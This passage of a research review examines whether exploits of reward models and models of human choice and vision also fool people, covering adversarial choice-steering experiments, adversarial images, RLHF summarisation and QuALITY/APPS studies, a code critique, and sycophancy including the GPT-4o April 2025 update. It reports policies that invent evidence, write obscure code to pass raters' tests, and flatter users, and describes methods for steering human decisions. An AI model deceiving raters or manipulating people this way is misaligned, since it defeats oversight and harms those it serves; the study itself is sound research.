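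Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can't find or correct an exploit that both of its reward models overrate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested searching instead for answers on which the reward model and people disagree, which would also find errors that reward models share but people don't make. Bukharin and colleagues consider this too expensive and difficult, because people would have to judge answers throughout the search.

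## Exploits of models of human vision and choice, tested on people

Showing people finished exploits takes much less work than having them judge answers throughout the search. Psychologists and vision researchers have done this for several years, optimising an input against a model and then trying it on volunteers. Their tasks are much simpler than judging a chatbot's answer, so they can compare how people behave with and without the exploit. In some experiments the exploit worked on people nearly as often as on the model, and in others it barely affected them.

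### Steering a choice between two equal options

One experiment follows the steps of RLHF closely. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had people choose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. After each choice, a smiling or sad face showed whether it had earned a one-cent reward. Before each choice, an adversary, a program designed to make people prefer one of the squares, set whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not make the favoured square pay more often.

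The researchers first trained a substitute for the players, using data from 484 people who had played the game without the adversary. The substitute was a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier events forward, and it learned to predict each choice from the choices and rewards before it. The researchers then froze the network's weights and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the adversary each time the network chose the favoured square. Finally, 157 new people played against the adversary.

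The network chose the favoured square 76.4% of the time and people chose it 70% of the time. Without steering, both would choose it about 50% of the time, so roughly three quarters of the effect carried over to people (20 of 26.4 percentage points).

The adversary worked mainly by controlling which rewards people found. During the game, the network tracked each player's choices, and the adversary used the network's internal state to predict the next one. It put rewards on the favoured square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. If it places all 50 rewards, 25 per square, on trials where the player has a 90% chance of choosing the favoured square, the player finds on average 22.5 of that square's rewards and 2.5 of the other's. The player then reasonably concludes that the favoured square gives more rewards.

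Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that people may have followed the adversary less than the network did because the two groups of participants differed. Over-optimisation could also have contributed. The researchers trained adversaries with 18 combinations of settings, tested each at nine stages, and kept the one that did best against the network. This selection favours adversaries that exploit the network's own errors. The researchers warn that such a network may predict people badly in situations that never arose in ordinary play. To limit this problem, they kept the network small, with 10 units in its recurrent layer. They also propose retraining it on people's responses to the adversary and repeating the process, as developers do when they collect fresh labels on a policy's answers.

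A second adversary learned to steer simulated players that followed Q-learning, a standard rule that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. Those players chose the favoured square 73.4% of the time. The researchers then swapped the adversaries. The network fitted to people chose the favoured square only 58.1% of the time against the adversary trained on Q-learners, and the Q-learning model chose it 55.2% of the time against the adversary trained on the network. No people took part in the swap, but the drop from 76.4% to 58.1% suggests that an attack on people needs a model of people rather than a generic model of learning.

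### Inattention and trust

The same method had a smaller effect on people's attention. In a go/no-go task, people press the space bar when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one. The rare shape appeared on 35 of the 350 trials, and the adversary could choose only which ones. It had trained on a network fitted to data from 770 people, and it received no information about new players' responses.

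People make more mistakes on the rare shapes as the task goes on, so the adversary placed more of them towards the end. It still spread them out, because people stay alert when the rare shapes come close together. The 139 people who faced this order made an average of 11.7 errors, 23% more than the average of 9.5 for a random order.

The third task was a 10-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with a partner. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the partner chose how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to the choices of 232 people whose partner had made random repayments, then trained two adversaries to play the partner, one to earn as much as possible and the other to leave both players with equal earnings.

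The selfish adversary repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It played against 209 people and earned significantly more than the random partner or the fair adversary. The fair adversary played against 155 people and left a significantly smaller gap between the two players' earnings than either of the others. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than with the network. Both had trained against the same model of people, but one exploited the players and the other treated them fairly because the researchers had rewarded them for different things.

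### The choice engineering competition

An international competition also used the game with two equal options. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to submit ways of steering people, to test whether quantitative models of choice would work better than the qualitative psychological principles that advertisers and governments commonly use. Entrants could submit a static schedule, which fixed every reward in advance, or a dynamic one, which responded to each player's choices. Each side again had 25 rewards, and 3,521 people made 100 choices each.

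*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes RaCaS, the entry that steered people best. It is a dynamic algorithm built on the psychological assumption that people like regularity. It first rewarded every second choice of the favoured side, then every third, fourth and fifth. If a player tried the other side, the pattern stopped until the player returned. The algorithm put the other side's rewards on trials where the favoured side also had one, and left the rest for the end of the game.

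Two versions of RaCaS led people to choose the favoured side 70.4% and 69.2% of the time, more often than any other entry did. Players chose that side about twice as often as the other but found roughly three times as many rewards there, so it looked better to them. Part of their preference may therefore be ordinary learning from a misleading sample. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that regularity itself also attracted people, but they could not separate this from related motives such as a wish for control.

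Players who followed the pattern collected slightly fewer rewards. Those who split their choices fairly evenly, with 40% to 60% on the favoured side, collected 28 on average, and the rest collected 24.6. The money in this game measures how well people chose, independently of their own opinion, and RLHF usually lacks such a measure.

The organisers reached a different conclusion about the competition. Loewenstein (2025) reports in a talk abstract that schedules based on quantitative models were the most effective. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition*, a news release about an article by Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, also favours mathematical models over psychological intuition. Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, a press report based on that release, gives the most specific account. It says a model called CATIE was better than both Q-learning models and psychological strategies.

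The two conclusions may be about different parts of the competition. RaCaS was a dynamic entry, and an earlier preprint by the organisers covers only the static track. If CATIE won the static track, the best fixed schedule came from a quantitative model and the best adaptive one from a psychological principle. RaCaS beat one of the static schedules by about five percentage points, but it could react to each player, so its lead does not show that psychological principles are better than models.

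CATIE's success also leaves open whether models that predict choices better also steer people better, because a schedule's effect depends on how its designers optimised it as well as on the model they used. Loewenstein presents the competition as a new way to compare cognitive models, beyond traditional statistical methods. It would add little to those methods if the models that fitted ordinary choices best always steered people best. RaCaS did about as well as the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues without a fitted model, so a large effect is evidently possible without a good prediction of each choice.

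### Altered pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Experiments on vision use adversarial pictures like those that fool image classifiers. The substitute is usually a network trained to label photographs, not fitted to people's responses to altered ones. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering random patterns, to minimize the time they had to notice its original content. The participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

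The researchers optimised each alteration against ten networks at once to improve transfer. In front of each network they added a layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which is enough for people to notice but not enough to change what they see when they have time to look.

An alteration could cause errors just by obscuring the picture. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also tested each alteration flipped upside down, which kept its size and texture but almost eliminated its effect on networks. People were less accurate when the alteration was the right way up. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but only marginal for spiders and snakes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023)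 report an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright alteration than with the flipped one (95% confidence interval), for what appear to be the same 38 people.

In a further test, neither answer on offer was correct. People saw, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, they chose the class that the alteration favoured more often than the 50% expected by chance. The alterations had therefore pushed people towards a particular answer rather than simply confusing them. This effect was statistically significant for quick responses but not for slow ones.

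Elsayed and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it differed from the label people had given the unaltered photograph, because they assumed the alteration was too small to change the true class. They point out that a study of people with unlimited time would need a better standard than people's own labels. Researchers who test whether RLHF misleads raters also need a better standard than the raters' own judgments.

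### Guessing what a network sees

People can sometimes work out why a network gave a strange answer. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed each of 200 people 48 patterns that look meaningless but that networks confidently label as familiar objects. Each pattern appeared with the network's label and a random alternative, and people were asked which label was the network's. They picked the right one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When all 48 labels were on offer, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance, and the figure was 90% when the researchers simply asked what the picture was.

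Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that Zhou and Firestone counted the people who agreed with the network instead of the answers that matched. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those with exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of pictures, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them.

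Agreement also depended heavily on the alternative labels. One pattern contained a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano. People might choose "volcano" over a random alternative because of the colour, without seeing a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues therefore offered alternatives that shared the same obvious features, such as a lighter and a table lamp. Across ten such pictures, agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%. Guessing among the four labels would give 25%.

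Another experiment used 20 pictures that at least nine out of ten networks labeled alike. When the alternatives were closely matched, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance, so agreement among networks did not predict transfer to people in this experiment. The networks evidently shared features that people did not use.

These results provide little evidence about how easily people make mistakes, because most of the pictures showed nothing real, and in most of the experiments people were trying to guess a network's answer. Someone who guesses well has understood the network's error without making it.

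### Small changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much smaller alterations affect people who can look for as long as they want. They showed people two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, side by side. They had altered one copy to make networks lean towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and they asked which looked more like a cat. Both copies contained the same omelette, so only the alterations could systematically guide the choice.

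With changes of at most 2 brightness steps out of 255, people chose the networks' preferred copy on 52% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network that had not been used to create the alterations chose it on 85.3%. On the Bradley–Terry scale that reward models use, these rates correspond to gaps of 0.08 and 1.76 between the two copies. The effect on people was real but about 22 times smaller on this scale. It grew as the researchers raised the limit from 2 steps to 16. Averaged over all four limits, people chose the preferred copy on roughly 55% to 57% of trials.

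The networks' biases also only weakly predicted which pictures would affect people. In three experiments of this kind, the correlation between people's bias on each picture and an unseen network's bias ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute a small part of people's weak response to inattention, which pulls answers towards 50%. They suggest the main reasons are that people learn from richer surroundings than a set of photographs, use vision for more than naming objects, see scenes in three dimensions, and have brains with many feedback connections that ordinary image networks lack.

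People also judged alterations from a self-attention network more convincing than those from a convolutional network that was equally accurate on ordinary photographs. The self-attention network relied more on shape, as people do, and its alterations followed the edges of objects more closely.

People made few errors when they had to classify a single altered picture, even with the largest alterations, so these results don't show that they saw a cat in the omelette. The alteration influenced their choice between two pictures that were otherwise the same. Raters in RLHF also compare two items, so a slight cue is most likely to decide the outcome when the answers are about equally good.

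### Networks trained to resist attack

A different kind of substitute can produce much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. They used each network to alter photographs of animals, then showed each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds to people recruited online, who chose among nine categories.

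The total Euclidean length of each alteration was limited to 30, while two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random changes of that length do not affect what people see, and alterations from an ordinary network mostly had no effect either. But with alterations from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. In a targeted version, 60% of answers named the animal that the researchers had chosen in advance, compared with 11% for guessing.

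Mixing in part of a real photograph of the chosen animal, within the same limit, had no effect. The changes computed with the trained networks were far more efficient. Fooling people still took an alteration about twice as large as fooling a second network of the same kind. The effect on people was much the same for any exposure between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

Adversarial training stops a network from relying on the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. The remaining features are closer to the ones people use, so an optimiser has to change something people can see in order to change the network's answer. Like the defended classifiers that Fenaux and colleagues studied, people are easier to fool through a defended substitute. A reward model retrained on its own exploits may move closer to raters in the same way. However, training against larger alterations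 was not always better, as networks trained against alterations of length 3 steered people more efficiently than those trained against length 1 or length 10.

Whether the people in this experiment made a mistake is debatable. If most viewers see a bird in an altered photograph of a dog, it is arguably now a picture of a bird. Gaziv and colleagues scored the answers against the original photograph, so any other answer was a mistake by definition.

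### Why some effects are large and others small

To compare tasks with different numbers of options, one can rescale each result as $(p-c)/(1-c)$, where $p$ is how often people gave the answer the attack was meant to produce and $c$ is the chance level. A value of 0% means no effect, and 100% means people always gave that answer.

| Experiment | Basis of the attack | People's rate | Chance | Rescaled effect |
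|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues, two squares | Network fitted to people's choices in the same game | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, RaCaS | Psychological principle | 69.8% | 50% | 40% |
| Gaziv and colleagues, targeted | Adversarially trained image network | 60% | 11% | 55% |
| Dujmović and colleagues, closely matched labels | Ordinary image network | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |
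| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest alteration | Several ordinary image networks | 52% | 50% | 4% |

The attacks in the first three rows all relied on something that people respond to. One way to find it is to fit a model to the behaviour under test. The swapped adversaries give the clearest evidence that this fitting matters, because the game and the limits stayed the same. But RaCaS started from a known human tendency, and adversarial training made an image network more like people without any data on how they respond to altered pictures. A reward model has the advantage of the first method because it learns from raters' own choices.

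The gap between the two studies that altered real photographs is partly due to the size of the alterations. Gaziv and colleagues allowed a typical change of about 20 steps out of 255 per colour value, ten times the smallest limit that Veerabadran and colleagues used. But a large change in the wrong direction has little effect, as was the case for changes of the same size made using the ordinary network. This matches the alignment formula for a small step.

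Time pressure seems to matter mostly for weak exploits. Elsayed and colleagues had to show their pictures for less than a tenth of a second, and people who could look longer were generally not fooled. The stronger alterations by Gaziv and colleagues worked just as well at 800 milliseconds. That is still less than a second, so the result is not evidence about people who study a picture carefully or check a claim before approving it.

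Repeated interaction helped RaCaS influence players in the choice games. An altered picture has one chance to work, whereas RaCaS had 100 trials to learn how a player behaved, and its influence on players grew through most of the game. The static schedule that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues used for comparison could not adapt, but people still chose the side it favoured roughly 65% of the time. Comparing two finished answers is closer to playing against the static schedule, because neither answer can change in response to the rater's doubts.

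## Exploits of reward models, tested on human raters

As a policy trains harder against a reward model, real raters' approval rises and then falls, much as a gold reward model's score does in simulations. Raters in an OpenAI summarisation project came to dislike text that the reward model still scored highly, so the exploits did not transfer to them. But in a later experiment with harder tasks and tight time limits, raters approved of more wrong answers after training than before. In part of that experiment, the policy could do little better than guess between two answers.

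### Summaries that raters came to dislike

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They optimised several policies against one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward model scores went with lower human preference.

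Three of the policies trained against this reward model, with penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 from the starting model. The over-optimised policy whose summaries appear in the paper had reached 250. Spread over 48 tokens, a divergence of 250 means that each token was typically about 180 times as likely as under the starting model.

The printed summaries nearly all follow one template. For a post about a replacement employee who spent the working day watching Netflix, the policy's summary began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and went on to swear about the "policy" at work. Most of the others contain the same misspellings and end with "pls halp". The summaries still convey roughly what each post was about, but any rater would see that they are badly written.

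This text was unlike anything in the reward model's training set, which held about 47,000 comparisons and no summaries from a policy with a divergence above 3.2. A test of a later reward model of the same size also suggests where the pleas for help came from. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers were not asking for advice. The reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time, compared with 26% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, where a request for advice often belongs in the summary, so the smaller model had probably learned to reward the request itself.

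Before training the final reward models, the researchers had raters judge summaries from policies optimised against an earlier reward model. These judgements made up about 12,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons. The final policies had divergences of 14 and 18, within the range that raters had covered by then. Raters preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. They preferred the larger policy's summaries roughly 70% of the time, or about 65% after a correction for length.

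### Fidelity on optimised summaries

The same project measured how often the reward models agreed with raters before and after optimisation. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so no pair was easy to judge just because one model was better than another. For comparison, the project included ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one.

| Agreement with a rater | Pairs from the model before RLHF | Pairs from the model after RLHF |
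|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

At a divergence of 14, there is no clear sign that the larger reward model had become a worse copy of the raters. Its fidelity fell by 7.4 points, which looks like the start of over-optimisation. But raters' agreement with one another on the optimised summaries also fell, by 10.4 points with a standard error of about 6, so the pairs may have become harder to judge.

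This test can miss a fault that all of a policy's summaries share. The researchers found one weakness by having people edit summaries to improve them. When the edit made a summary longer, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time and other raters preferred it 88.6% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the reward model preferred it 66.0% of the time and the raters 76.2%. The reward model therefore overvalued length compared with the raters.

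Summaries are fairly easy to judge because a rater can read the whole post, and these raters had unusual preparation. They trained on examples with feedback from the researchers, had to pass a test of speed and agreement, and wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the post. On one set of comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

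In an earlier summarisation project, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, raters preferred summaries copied from the source text, and the policy learned to copy. The raters considered the results good, but the researchers considered them fairly poor. If the researchers' judgement is the standard, copying was a shared exploit, whereas most of the 2020 project's failures were obvious to raters. The two projects also differed in model size and in how they collected labels, so better training of raters may not fully explain the difference.

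### Wrong answers that raters approved

Wen and colleagues used tasks whose answers they could check without relying on the raters' opinion. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

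For the questions, the researchers trained one policy against each of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. Both policies started from Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that the researchers had first fine-tuned to imitate human-written arguments.

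Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they used a rule that gave the programming policy a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule after watching raters in a pilot study write an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two raters' verdicts did with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49. The rule is a substitute for the raters that the researchers built by hand from what they knew about them, without fitting it to labels.

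Thirty-five native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to the questions, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. Each group judged outputs for 250 problems without knowing whether a model had been through RLHF, and raters earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes per question and ten per program. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,800 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, so most raters could only search it for relevant lines. Those judging programs could write and run their own tests.

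RLHF raised approval in all three settings and barely changed correctness.

| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Approval of wrong outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two-test rule | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

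The last column covers only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, so that the two results are compared on the same questions. In the task-specific setting, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

The first two columns make it possible to separate misplaced approval from misplaced rejection. Let $f$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and $m$ the share that are correct but rejected. The error rate is $f+m$, and approval is the share of correct outputs plus $f-m$. If correctness stays the same,

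$$\Delta f=\tfrac12(\Delta\text{error}+\Delta\text{approval}),\qquad \Delta m=\tfrac12(\Delta\text{error}-\Delta\text{approval}).$$

For programs, $f$ rises by about 14 points and $m$ hardly changes, so nearly all the new errors favoured the policy. The pattern is similar with the general reward model, where $f$ rises by 8.4 points and $m$ falls by 1. With the task-specific reward model, $f$ rises by 10.8 points and $m$ by 4.8. Almost a third of the new errors in that case were rejections of correct answers, which suggests that training had partly made the arguments confusing instead of persuasive.

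Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. The raters also tried at least as hard. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF outputs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The programs show most clearly how an exploit carried over to human raters. Raters wrote three to five tests for each program, and the policy never saw those tests in training. Yet in the cases Wen and colleagues examined, the policy's wrong programs passed all of the raters' tests, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained policy's program fooled the rater although it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the starting model's program passed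 58.3% and did not fool the rater. The trained policy's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters could not easily follow the code and had to rely on their tests.

When answering the questions, both models invented evidence, but the starting model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or contradicted its own answer. After RLHF, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations more plausible. One wrong answer about academic publishing cited made-up figures for economic benefits, and the rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

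When Wen and colleagues trained a policy on true correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled raters far less often. The effect therefore depended on the reward and was not a general consequence of reinforcement learning.

### A policy that could do little better than guess

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on these experiments and found problems in the code. In the question-answering task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage. They could therefore score how convincing the argument sounded but could not check it against the passage. The policy received only the first part of the passage, cut to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the full and shortened versions and classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer.

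That sets a low ceiling on correctness. If a policy answers every question it has the information for and guesses the rest, it will be right about

$$0.13+0.87\times0.5\approx 0.57$$

of the time, only a little better than guessing throughout. The finding that RLHF barely improved correctness on the questions could hardly have come out otherwise. In the reviewers' own run of the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, which leaves the argument as the only part that training could improve. This is the case in the three-feature example where correctness is out of reach.

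The reviewers then repeated the training with the general reward model, but replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also had the policy reason before answering and adjusted the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

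To separate the effects of these changes, the reviewers went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so the missing text was the main obstacle to learning. They report that reward hacking, by which they mean a rising reward-model score with falling correctness, had nevertheless disappeared. But a policy can become more persuasive while its correctness stays flat, which is what the original paper claimed to have found. The reviewers did not repeat the study with human raters, so they could not tell whether the policy in this run misled people.

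They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model or on the programs. The code for the programming task had a milder form of the same problem. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code that raters find hard to read. The reviewers think this probably does not explain most of the effect on programs.

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to mimic a rater with little time, who cannot check a long text either. They still regard the deception as unintended because they had never prompted, fine-tuned or directly rewarded a policy to deceive people. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They described the experiment as a model organism, meaning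 a system built to display a fault so that others can study it.

The reply is reasonable about hurried raters but does not justify hiding the passage from the policy. A developer who wants correct answers would let the policy read it. The raters could also read the passage, and judges in the earlier research that inspired the setup had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The original paper presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and did not mention that the passage was missing, so readers could not have known that the policy usually lacked the information it needed.

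The review does not overturn the human verdicts, and it weakens the result for programs least. Optimisation against a reward that imitated raters produced outputs that misled people who had taken no part in the training. The experiments with questions show what can happen when a policy can't find the right answer but can still argue well. This could also happen with a complete text if the problem is too hard for the model. The experiments don't measure how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the reviewers' one corrected run suggests that a policy able to earn reward by being right will often do so.

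### Answers that agree with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) compared answers that corrected a user's false belief with answers that agreed with it. People and preference models (reward models trained on comparisons) both sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Sycophancy therefore worked on both the substitute and its target, at least on some questions.

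The researchers also used best-of-$n$ sampling to optimise answers against the preference model for Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. Two kinds of sycophancy increased as $n$ grew: giving kinder feedback on work that the user said they liked, and repeating the user's mistakes. An improved preference model, which the researchers call non-sycophantic, consistently selected less sycophantic answers, so the original model's scores were partly responsible for the sycophancy.

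Together, these two results do not fully show that RLHF fools raters. As Wen and colleagues point out, the sycophantic answers that people judged came from a model instructed to deceive them. The study shows that people can fall for such answers, but the ones they saw did not come from optimisation against the preference model.

The bias in ordinary human labels appears to be modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three human preference datasets using a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

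A small bias in raters' choices can have a large effect after optimisation. Suppose that raters choose an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the agreeing answer a score advantage of 0.2. A policy that fully optimises the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.05$, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used for their final policies, the odds rise by a factor of about 55. A policy that started out agreeing half the time would then agree 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but a policy's answers can still be much more one-sided than the raters' labels.

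If raters prefer agreement mainly when the user is right, an accurate reward model would score agreement highly only in those cases. A less accurate one might learn that agreement is good in general, and the policy would then agree with users who are wrong. Careful raters would reject those answers, so the error would come from how the reward model was fitted. When raters themselves cannot tell that the user is wrong, the reward model learns the error from their ratings.

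### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One widely reported case of sycophancy involved user reactions as well as the usual training signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

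OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its forum, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

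Users' clicks differ from paid raters' labels. A paid rater usually compares two answers to a stranger's question and follows instructions about what makes an answer good. A user reacts to an answer in their own conversation, so any flattery is aimed at the person judging it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll draw the same distinction. They accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but consider this weak evidence about training on annotators' labels.

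*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups, responded well to the updated model. Some expert testers thought it seemed slightly "off", but the company trusted the A/B results and launched it. Complaints followed within days. A compliment may please someone who reads one answer but seem suspicious when every answer contains one. If so, the exploit worked on users who judged single answers but not on people who had seen enough answers to notice the pattern.

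The case fits the idea of a shared exploit, with users as the target, because training on users' approval produced behaviour that they approved of in tests but the company judged harmful. It is unclear how much of the behaviour the clicks caused, because the update added them and weakened the primary signal at the same time. The clicks may have taught the model to flatter, or the weakened primary signal may have stopped suppressing a tendency the model already had. Training one version with the clicks and the primary signal at full strength, and another with the primary signal weakened and no clicks, would help to separate the two causes.
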